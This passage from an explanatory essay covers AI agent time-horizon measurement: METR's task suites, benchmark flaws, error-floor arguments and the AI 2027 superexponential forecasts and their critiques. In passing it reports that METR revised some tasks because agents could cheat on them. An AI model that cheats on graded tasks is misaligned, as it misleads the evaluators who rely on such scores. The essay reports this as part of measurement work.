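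In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped using the benchmark and reported that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests. Those tasks make up about 16% of the whole set. An agent that solved every sound task and failed every flawed one would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% was close to the practical maximum. A later OpenAI review of the harder SWE-Bench Pro found roughly 30% of its tasks flawed, according to The Decoder. If 30% of tasks were flawed at every task length, a perfect agent would succeed on only 70% of them and so have no 80% horizon, and an imperfect agent's measured 50% horizon would be about half its true length.

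Physics benchmarks had similar faults. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review answers that graders had marked wrong. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of 152 apparent errors were the fault of the question, the reference answer or the grader. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, corrections raised GPT-5.6-Sol's average score from 47.3% to 78.7%. The reviewers looked only at questions the model had failed on every attempt, so flawed questions it happened to get right may have inflated the corrected score.

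Real errors remained after the corrections, many of them on questions that a model sometimes got right. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 91.4% of the remaining Humanity's Last Exam questions at least once in four attempts, so the questions it never solved account for only about 40% of its failures.

An earlier benchmark clean-up also found that models still made real errors after faulty questions were corrected. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) corrected samples from 15 older benchmarks. Faulty questions or answers explained more than half of the apparent failures on most of them. Yet no model got every question right on most of the corrected benchmarks, although some were as simple as primary-school arithmetic. Vendrow and colleagues blame the habit of retiring a benchmark once scores reach 90% to 95%, which gives developers little reason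 to remove models' last errors.

### Facts too rare to learn

For one kind of error, there is a proof that it cannot fall below a certain level under stated conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from any pattern. Their bound depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once:

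error rate ≥ singleton rate − small corrections

If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model (one trained only to predict text) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. When many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The model has to guess those, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

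More data may not help much if new text also brings new rare facts. But the bound applies only if the model is calibrated, which roughly means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in the training text. Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A system with a database and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to the rest.

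An agent that admits ignorance avoids a false statement but doesn't complete the task. To do that, it needs a way to look up the fact, and agents with web access or a project's documentation often have one. The bound also applies only to arbitrary facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) found no statistical reason for such errors on systematic matters like arithmetic, or on facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. Much of a programming task is more like arithmetic than like recalling arbitrary facts.

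Kalai and colleagues also describe an apparent error floor that a later model got below. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although there is only one. Voting would not have helped, because no attempt was right. The task is hard partly because the model receives words as multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spells the word out one letter at a time and counts reliably.

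Sometimes the scaffold limits performance. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a scaffold that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. After also correcting a few grading errors, Princeton's *HAL* agent leaderboard team declared the benchmark solved.

### Long contexts and unfamiliar situations

Errors could also persist because steps become less reliable as an agent's record of earlier work grows. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 runs and concluded that success falls faster with task length than it would at a constant error rate. One model, Qwen3 30B, solved 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant error rate, it would have solved 33% of tasks four times as long, but it solved 22.2%.

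The average success rate across all ten models, however, fell less than a constant failure rate would predict. It dropped from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, rather than to about 34%. Differences between models could explain part of that gap. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the failure rate rises during a run, and that success collapses within as few as 16 steps when agents direct their own work.

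Such results can't separate the effect of a long record from that of harder steps. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing each stage of a long task separately, predicting the success rate for the whole task from the results, and comparing that prediction with the actual rate. If an agent completes each of ten stages 99% of the time, it should finish the whole task about 90% of the time. If it finishes only 70% of the time, ordinary compounding can't explain the difference, though finding the cause would take more experiments.

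Long contexts would impose a lasting floor on per-step error only if developers couldn't avoid them. The million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment avoided them by leaving the history out of each call. That is harder when a step depends on many earlier decisions.

Errors in unfamiliar situations may be harder to eliminate. Vendrow and colleagues found that several models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first more than 85% of the time. Most of their models also failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen because there is no spoon, and finds that "it got full of ink". The models said "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. These results date from early 2025, and developers can train away each such weakness once they find it.

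But agents keep meeting new situations. Suppose 1% of the subtasks an agent meets have changed since its training, perhaps because of new software versions, and it gets a tenth of those wrong. Its error rate can't fall below 0.1%, however well it handles everything else. This minimum would fall if developers updated the model more often or if it got better at handling new situations.

A floor on per-step error caps an agent's task horizon, but repairing mistakes can raise that cap. Rahman and colleagues argue that failure on long tasks depends less on how often agents err than on whether they find and undo the first mistake. Repairing 90% of mistakes would raise the cap tenfold. But repair does little for an agent that has misread its instructions and checks its work against the same misreading.

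### What data would reveal a floor

A per-step error floor would slow horizon growth by the same proportion at every success rate. With a success ceiling, the 50% horizon would keep growing while success on the shortest tasks stayed at, say, 99.5% across model generations. Nearly every agent would fail faulty tasks in every run, and an expert who inspected those tasks would find the fault.

The 50% and 80% horizons can't show whether agents have a success ceiling just below 100%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. But a ceiling of 99.5% would shorten the 80% horizon by only about 2%, so the two trends would remain almost as similar, even though there would be no 99.9% horizon.

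Detecting rare failures directly takes many tasks. If an agent makes no mistakes in N independent attempts, its true failure rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.5% or higher therefore takes about 600 flawless attempts, and ruling out 0.01% or higher takes about 30,000. METR's suite has 66 very short tasks. Repeating them many times would not be enough, because they may not include the situations that cause an agent to fail.

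METR considers roughly 300 diverse tasks per length band necessary to measure a 99% horizon. Even with that many, an agent that failed 3 could have a true failure rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Gus Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the Weibull curve from the logistic at failure rates near 0.01%.

The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time, and a few failures can greatly change the estimate. METR's formula would give Claude Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but about four minutes or more if its failures on tasks under 15 minutes were removed.

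Any error floor must be below Opus 4.6's failure rate, which is about 0.1% per minute of human work if the rate is constant. A floor of 0.01% per minute would cap the 50% horizon at about 115 hours, almost four times as long as METR's longest task. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite, and for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, such a floor would account for only about 14% of the remaining errors.

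## The claim that horizons must become infinite, and the forecasts that use it

A per-step error floor would keep every task horizon finite. Some forecasters still expect horizons to become infinite, and their main reason has little to do with per-step error. They argue that AI will eventually be at least as good as people at tasks of every length, and that such a system would have no finite horizon. To become infinite, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

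### Ten-year tasks and 160-year tasks

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, made this argument in a 2025 comment on METR's original results. He imagined an AI that could do ten-year tasks with almost perfect reliability but could not do 160-year tasks. On an exponential trend, it would need four more doublings to reach those, which might take two years. Kokotajlo found that implausible and expected AI to jump at some point from very long tasks to tasks of any length.

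When a reader asked what the argument was, Kokotajlo restated it as a definition. A "t-AGI" can do basically everything that professionals can do in time t, just as well and more cheaply. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches professionals at everything, is therefore a t-AGI with an infinite t. Kokotajlo accepted that this works only if the horizon compares AI with people. If it measures the longest task an AI can do at all, it could grow smoothly for a billion years and stay finite.

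METR's horizon is defined by a fixed AI success rate, such as 50%, however often people succeed at the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues did write that AGI would have an infinite horizon, but they left any acceleration out of their forecast. One of them explained that including it would have meant guessing whether each doubling takes 10% or 20% less time than the last.

Another reader compared the horizon to the thinking time a chess grandmaster would need to beat the best program. That time would have risen steadily until programs overtook people, soon after IBM's Deep Blue, and then become infinite, even though the quality of the programs' play would not have jumped. An infinite horizon could likewise mean only that people are no longer a useful yardstick.

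The argument also gives no reason to expect AGI sooner. Its premise is that AGI will arrive at some point, and its conclusion is that horizons must start growing faster than exponentially before then. A forecaster who thought a one-month horizon was enough for AGI, then became convinced that AGI needs an infinite one, should forecast a later date.

Kokotajlo had a separate argument that does affect the date. People have a limited number of skills that AI lacks, and he expected most of them to be needed even for fairly short tasks. Going from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks requires many new skills, but going from one day of work to ten requires few. If AI gains skills at a constant rate, its horizon should then double faster as it gets longer. He suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. He and his colleague Eli Lifland calculated that this would bring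 AGI in 2028.

METR's tasks show little sign of this so far. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rose by almost the same amount with each doubling of task length beyond 30 minutes. But the longest of those tasks takes 30 hours, and the skills argument is mostly about work that takes weeks or years.

### What AI 2027 assumed

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) quantified the idea for *AI 2027*. They predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods started with METR's 80% horizon in March 2025, which was 15 minutes, and extended it with a first doubling time of 4.5 months.

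Lifland gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to something slower. Nikola Jurkovic's figures were 40%, 50% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. These probabilities did not include any speed-up from AI helping with AI research, which the forecasters added separately to every case.

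They gave three main reasons for the superexponential case, none of which concerns per-step error. First, METR's data showed shorter doubling times since 2024. Second, developers had begun to train models heavily on agent tasks, which might explain that change. Third, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller for people than the step from one-day to two-day tasks.

Lifland and Jurkovic also did not rely on the infinite-horizon argument. In a footnote, they doubted that it applied to METR's measure, because METR grades an AI on its absolute success rate. The horizon may stay finite as long as success keeps falling with task length, as it does for people. Yet the curve they chose gives an infinite horizon at a definite date.

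In May 2025 Lifland revised the model so that the probability of superexponential growth started at 25% and rose as horizons lengthened. This change and others, mainly a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, moved his median date from August 2027 to February 2029.

### The doubling factor

The doubling factor d is the ratio of the time one doubling takes to the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes a time T, all the doublings together take

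T + dT + d²T + … = T / (1 − d)

For d = 0.9, the doubling times add up to ten times the first. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around December 2028. The table compares that curve with one whose doubling time is constant. Its last column gives the per-step error the agent would need if horizons were inversely proportional to error.

| Doublings | Months at d = 0.9 | Months at d = 1 | 80% horizon | Error, as a share of the starting error |
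|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 minutes | 1 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 22.5 | 8 hours | 1/32 |
| 10 | 29.3 | 45 | 256 hours | about 1/1,000 |
| 20 | 39.5 | 90 | 131 working years | about 1/1,000,000 |
| 30 | 43.1 | 135 | 134,000 working years | about 1/1,000,000,000 |
| No limit | 45 | never | infinite | 0 |

The curve implies a particular path for the error. Let R be the time left until the horizon becomes infinite. After n doublings, R has shrunk to dⁿ of its starting value R₀, and the error ε has shrunk to 1/2ⁿ of its starting value ε₀. Eliminating n gives

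ε / ε₀ = (R / R₀)^k, where k = ln 2 / ln(1/d)

At d = 0.5, k is 1, so the error falls in a straight line to zero. At d = 0.9, k is about 6.6, so the error falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and 99% of it is gone by the halfway point. Accuracy gains then shrink from month to month, much as they do under exponential growth.

However, developers have to remove a larger share of the remaining errors each month. The share is about 14% in the first month, 50% in the month that begins ten months before the end, and 99% in the month that begins two months before the end. A factor of 0.9 therefore keeps growth close to exponential only for the first few doublings.

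Lifland and Jurkovic did not predict this path. It follows from their curve only if failure rates are constant and longer horizons come entirely from fewer unrecovered errors. If longer horizons come from new skills instead, the curve does not show how often an agent makes mistakes on steps it knows how to do.

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 10 years on METR's measure, and Jurkovic thought it would need about 1.5 months. Neither forecast requires the horizon to become infinite. The forecast dates depend on how much growth speeds up before the horizon reaches those lengths.

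### Effective compute instead of calendar time

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new version, the AI Futures Model. It applies d to effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. The first doubling of the horizon takes a certain number of tenfold increases in effective compute, and each later doubling takes d times as many as the one before.

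In an August 2026 AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained why he preferred this to calendar time. AI companies cannot keep expanding their spending and research staff at the current pace, so progress per year should eventually slow. But progress could speed up if AI takes over much of the research. A curve drawn against calendar time would mix these effects with the difficulty of the next doubling.

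When the group was preparing the model, Lifland's central estimate of d was 0.92. At that value, the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as its first doubling took. The date depends on how fast effective compute grows. If that growth stopped before that point, the horizon would stay finite even though d was below 1.

If prediction error falls as a power of compute, as in the derivation by Fogelson and colleagues, each halving of the error requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so d is exactly 1. Scaling laws for prediction error therefore do not support a value below 1, and a forecaster who expects one needs another reason to think that horizon doublings get easier.

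With the model's default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1 delays the forecast arrival of superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task) from July 2034 to some time after 2045. With a set of faster assumptions, raising d from 0.85 to 1 delays it from December 2027 to November 2034.

A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. Lifland thought that automating a company's coding would require a horizon of about 125 years, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that one of the forecasters confirmed. Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour, the next doubling takes seven months, and effective compute grows steadily. Reaching 125 working years requires about 18 doublings, which take 10.5 years at d = 1 but 5.7 years at d = 0.92. A required horizon a thousand times longer would add almost six years at d = 1 but only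 11 months at d = 0.92.

### Why later doublings might be easier

Lifland bases his case for a d below 1 partly on the infinite-horizon argument and partly on what he calls long-horizon agency, which is the ability to plan, break a task into parts, sense which approaches are promising, and notice and correct mistakes. He argues that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires learning more specialised knowledge, of which there is a great deal, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires better agency, which helps with almost every part of almost every long task. He concludes that improvement should come more suddenly at long horizons.

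Per-step reliability plays only a small part in this. One of the skills on the list is correcting mistakes, which would lengthen horizons even if an agent made mistakes as often as before, because it would repair a larger share of them. The forecasters also restrict their argument to tasks measured in human time. They say it need not hold for a measure of intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, and they expect a general index of AI capabilities to rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute.

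The main weakness is that nobody has measured how quickly doublings get easier. Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of various doublings from his own coding experience, without first checking what value of d his estimates implied. He expected doublings to get much easier only once tasks take weeks or months, so a constant d speeds up growth earlier than he thought it would. The group kept a constant d because they found no equally simple curve that fitted his judgement better.

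Lifland also gave some weight to how well the curve fits past horizons, but he told AXRP that his belief in eventual superexponential growth depends little on those data. The interviewer asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit a curve to the same data and put the infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland replied that forecasts will unavoidably depend on intuition until researchers agree on a trend to extrapolate.

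### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a critique of the *AI 2027* forecast. He criticized, among other things, the formula T/(1 − d), which gives the time until the horizon becomes infinite and does not depend on the starting horizon. An AI with a one-nanosecond horizon would therefore reach an infinite horizon on the same date as an AI with a 15-minute horizon. Another critic had tested this by running the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

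The forecasters replied in December that changing only the starting horizon misuses the curve. They believe the ease of a doubling depends on what the AI can already do, so a much shorter starting horizon should come with a much longer first doubling. By that rule, if the doubling at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months and d is 0.9, the doubling at 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite after about 163 years. This answers the objection logically, but it also means the forecast relies on knowing how long doublings take at each horizon, including horizons far longer than anyone has measured.

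titotal also argued that the stated reasons do not single out this curve. An amateur might manage a one-week job by following tutorials, he suggested, while a one-year job calls for years of experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from. If so, later doublings could be harder. In working time, a d of 0.9 implies that going from one month to two takes only about 63% as much progress as going from one day to two, and the forecasters had offered no measurement to support such a figure. They had also fixed d at 0.9 with no allowance for uncertainty, which Lifland had already changed in his May revision.

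The forecasters withdrew one supporting argument. They had suggested that growth looked more superexponential once they allowed for companies releasing models sooner after training, but titotal pointed out that shorter delays before release would make progress look faster than it was.

He also found that a programming error made the model overestimate how much AI was speeding up AI research. Fixing that error alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections and improvements prompted by outside criticism, plus a few of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

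The forecasters conceded that their original reasoning about the shape of the curve was underdeveloped, but concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. They defended publishing the model by arguing that the alternative was unaided intuition. That is a fair defence of making a forecast, but it does not reduce the uncertainty about the value of d.

### Very large is not infinite

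A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that superhuman AI needs only a very long horizon, not an infinite one. A software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing code does ten years of it. An AI that succeeds on 80% of ten-year tasks would exceed what one person can do, and its horizon could keep growing exponentially to 100 or 1,000 years. Chess programs kept improving long after they overtook people, and their ratings are still finite.

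Under the constant-rate formula, an AI can be very reliable on extremely long tasks and still have a finite horizon. Suppose an AI succeeds on 99% of million-year tasks. A ten-million-year task is at least as hard as ten of them in a row, so if failures are independent, the AI would succeed on at most about 90%. Its 50% horizon would be about 69 million years. One of the forecasters said this kind of reasoning was his main reason against forecasting a date when horizons become infinite, but he still found it hard to believe that an AI at the limits of intelligence would almost always fail at tasks of some length.

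An 80% horizon could be infinite if the failure rate fell as a task went on, but only if that rate, added up over an endless task, came to no more than −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. People do not meet that standard on METR's tasks, where their 50% horizon is about an hour and a half. An AI that exactly matched people at every task length would have the same horizon on METR's definition, rather than an infinite one. GPT-5 had already passed that horizon in 2025.

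Lifland answers by changing the definition of a horizon. In his version, described to AXRP, a typical person for the job works on each task until it is done, and Lifland assumes that the person always finishes eventually. The AI must succeed at least as efficiently as that person. An AI that beats the best people at almost every task should then succeed almost every time on tasks of every length.

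This definition works less well for very hard tasks, because METR counts only the times of people who succeed. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most mathematicians who tried never succeeded, so calling it a seven-year task is misleading. If most ten-year tasks are like that, an AI that completed half of them might be far better than any person and still have a finite horizon.

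Lifland also imagined coders who work 100 times faster than normal. If they can make 100 independent attempts in the usual time and recognise a success, they need only a 1.6% chance per attempt to succeed 80% of the time. Coders a million times faster would need a chance of less than two in a million per attempt. He took this as support for infinite horizons, but not proof.

The result depends on how people's success rate changes on very long tasks. If METR's logistic curve for people held at all lengths, the coders who work 100 times faster would have an 80% horizon of about 3,000 hours. With a Weibull curve and the human shape parameter of 0.37, it would be about 200 hours. For coders a million times faster, the logistic curve gives tens of millions of working years and the Weibull gives about two. All these horizons are finite because, under both curves, the human success rate falls towards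 zero as tasks get longer. The estimates differ so widely because nobody has timed people on tasks this long. The calculation also assumes that successes are easy to recognise.

### Measuring AI against people

Another way to make the argument precise is to define the human-relative horizon, the task length up to which an AI succeeds more often than people do. This horizon can become infinite without any error rate reaching zero, because the AI only has to keep succeeding more often than people as tasks get longer.

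Kokotajlo has used a simple model of this kind. Suppose that what a person achieves in time t is h₀ + ht, and what an AI achieves is a₀ + at. The AI starts ahead, so a₀ is larger than h₀, but it gains less from extra time, so a is smaller than h. The person catches up at

t* = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

As a approaches h, this time goes to infinity. The reader who raised the chess comparison on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that gains from extra time are not linear but usually shrink and eventually stop. The general point still holds, because two curves of other shapes can also stop crossing.

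The same thing happens with constant failure rates. Suppose people succeed on 95% of the shortest tasks and then fail on 0.1% of steps, while an AI succeeds on 99% of the shortest tasks but then fails on more than 0.1% of steps.

| AI's error per step | Human-relative horizon (steps) | AI's 50% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 41 | 342 |
| 0.11% | 412 | 621 |
| 0.101% | 4,124 | 676 |
| 0.1% | infinite | 683 |

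When the AI's per-step error falls from 0.11% to 0.1%, its human-relative horizon goes from 412 steps to infinity, while its 50% horizon grows by a tenth. Both the AI and people still fail most tasks of 1,000 steps.

A steady, straight-line improvement is also much more plausible for the gap between an AI's error and a person's than for the AI's error itself, which cannot fall below zero. Nothing special happens when the AI's error falls below the person's, so the gap can pass through zero at an ordinary pace. It would then be unremarkable for the horizon to become infinite at a finite date.

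*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calculates this horizon from METR's data, as the point where the logistic curves for an AI and for people cross. In the notation used earlier for METR's curve, with subscript A for the AI and P for people, setting the two success rates equal gives

log H = (β_A · log h_A − β_P · log h_P) / (β_A − β_P)

GPT-5 has an h of 137 minutes and a β of about 0.82, compared with 98 minutes and about 0.55 for people. The curves cross at about 4.5 hours, so GPT-5 did better than METR's participants on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. The horizon becomes infinite when the AI's curve is as shallow as the human one and the AI's 50% horizon is longer.

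Up to the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months. A hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a definite date, implied that AI would beat METR's participants at every task length from September 2026.

Claude Opus 4.5 came close to that point almost at once. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, less than twice that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

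The figure of 444 billion minutes comes almost entirely from the slope of Opus 4.5's curve. Its slope (β) was about 0.58, close to the human 0.55, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was about 0.84. If Opus 4.5 had kept its 50% horizon but had a curve as steep as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, its curve would have crossed the human one at about 38 hours. Failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, so an AI could lengthen its human-relative horizon by doing worse on them. One critic of the measure suspected that such failures partly explained Opus 4.5's result.

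The human data are also weak. METR plays down its participants' success rates because they had little incentive to finish long tasks. If properly motivated people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 drops from 840,000 years to 36 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The predicted date when horizons become infinite moves much less, to December 2026, or to April 2027 if people would succeed on 80%. Those dates depend on a rapid trend continuing, and critics noted that the steepness of models' curves had shown no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* itself puts the date at about 2029 if one extrapolates only the steepness.

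The infinity claim is therefore most defensible when it refers to the human-relative horizon, but it then loses most of its practical meaning. An infinite human-relative horizon can show that people no longer have an advantage on longer tasks, but not that an AI will finish a year-long project, because the horizon would be infinite even if both AI and people nearly always failed.

### The forecasts in 2026

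The AI Futures Project's forecasters have become more confident in superexponential growth since *AI 2027*. In an interview with AXRP, Lifland gave it a probability of 90%, up from 45%, although some of that 90% covers values of d so close to 1, such as 0.99, that the acceleration would hardly matter. He also said that agents' success curves should become flatter as they get better at long tasks, which would support his view, but that this did not seem to be happening yet.

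The forecasters' dates first moved later and then partly back. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The reasons for the change included a new version of METR's task suite and results for newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again, and the forecasters were somewhat more confident in them because they had better evidence and a better model.

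Lifland no longer expects METR's horizons to settle the question, since the task suite is almost too easy to measure the best agents. He had hoped to rely more on uplift, which is how much faster developers work with AI than without it. But METR has found uplift hard to measure, because few developers are now willing to work without AI.

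## What measured horizons have done since 2019

OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, and METR later estimated its 50% horizon at about two seconds. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR changed its task suite twice between those measurements and revised many of the intervening estimates. The table lists models that were among the most capable when they were released, with METR's 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

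| Release | Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | – | under 1 second |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 9 seconds | – | 2 seconds |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | – | 10 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | 1 minute |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) | 15 minutes |
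| April 2025 | o3 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) | 20 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) | 25 minutes |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes (81–411) | – | about 33 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) | about 26 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 12 hours (5.3–66 hours) | just over 1 hour |

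All the 80% horizons except Opus 4.6's come from the original suite. Those for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 are calculated from the slopes of their success curves. GPT-6 Astra is missing because its figure comes from a third, newer suite. All the Time Horizon 1.1 figures except Opus 4.6's predate a correction METR made in March 2026.

### Doubling times up to January 2026

In its first paper, in March 2025, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table's first and last models from that period imply nearly the same rate. Going from 2 seconds to 56 minutes takes 10.7 doublings, and the two models were released six years apart, so each doubling took 6.7 months on average. METR also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but only six models supported that estimate.

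After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that task horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Progress in 2025 was therefore around 50% faster than the historical rate. He had seen reasonable arguments for much faster growth, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. He thought this could have produced an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and he saw no very large jump from any single model.

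In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or the human completion time of 53 others, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to new software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

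It did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so its trend from 2019 combines their old scores with new scores for later models. The table compares the doubling times from the two suites.

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days (hybrid) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

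The trend since 2019 was the same in both suites, but the recent trend was about a fifth faster in the new one. Much of the difference comes from shorter horizons for the models at the start of the recent trend. In the original suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and the November 2023 version 8.5 minutes. In the new suite, their horizons were 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, and that of Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, was about 4 minutes. The new suite shows almost no progress for a year, followed by a steeper climb. Recent models also had longer horizons in the new suite, by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5.

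METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. It considers the new suite better overall. But the change shows that a doubling time fitted to nearly three years of models can shift by 20% when METR revises its tasks and testing software, even though most of the models are the same.

### Reaching the end of the task suite

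Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had included a penalty that made every success curve slightly too shallow. The penalty affected the strongest models most, and according to METR, the correction cut recent 50% horizon estimates by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 11 hours 59 minutes.

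The confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans more than three and a half doublings, or between 11 and 16 months of progress at the rates in Time Horizon 1.1. The interval is wide because few tasks were still hard for the model. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

A handful of tasks could therefore change the estimate a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The drop came almost entirely from removing tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one problem that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained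 on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate.

Even with that uncertainty, the result surprised forecasters who follow the measure closely. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By early March, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

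On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. The chart's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. METR says the chart does not include all of the most capable models, partly because each measurement takes at least one to two weeks.

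### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new suite that includes tasks estimated to take people much longer than earlier ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

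A working week is about 40 hours, which is three doublings of Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon. These doublings happened within a year of that model's release, so they took less than four months each on average, consistent with the new rate. The comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different suites. A 40-hour horizon is also near the top of the range that Cotra had considered likely for the end of 2026.

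Press accounts of the update say METR's earlier chart showed a doubling every four months. That was the rate for models since 2023 in Time Horizon 1.1, while the original rate was seven months. The new doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) falls between Time Horizon 1.1's figures for models since 2023 (131 days) and since 2024 (89 days), so on its own it doesn't show that growth has sped up since January.

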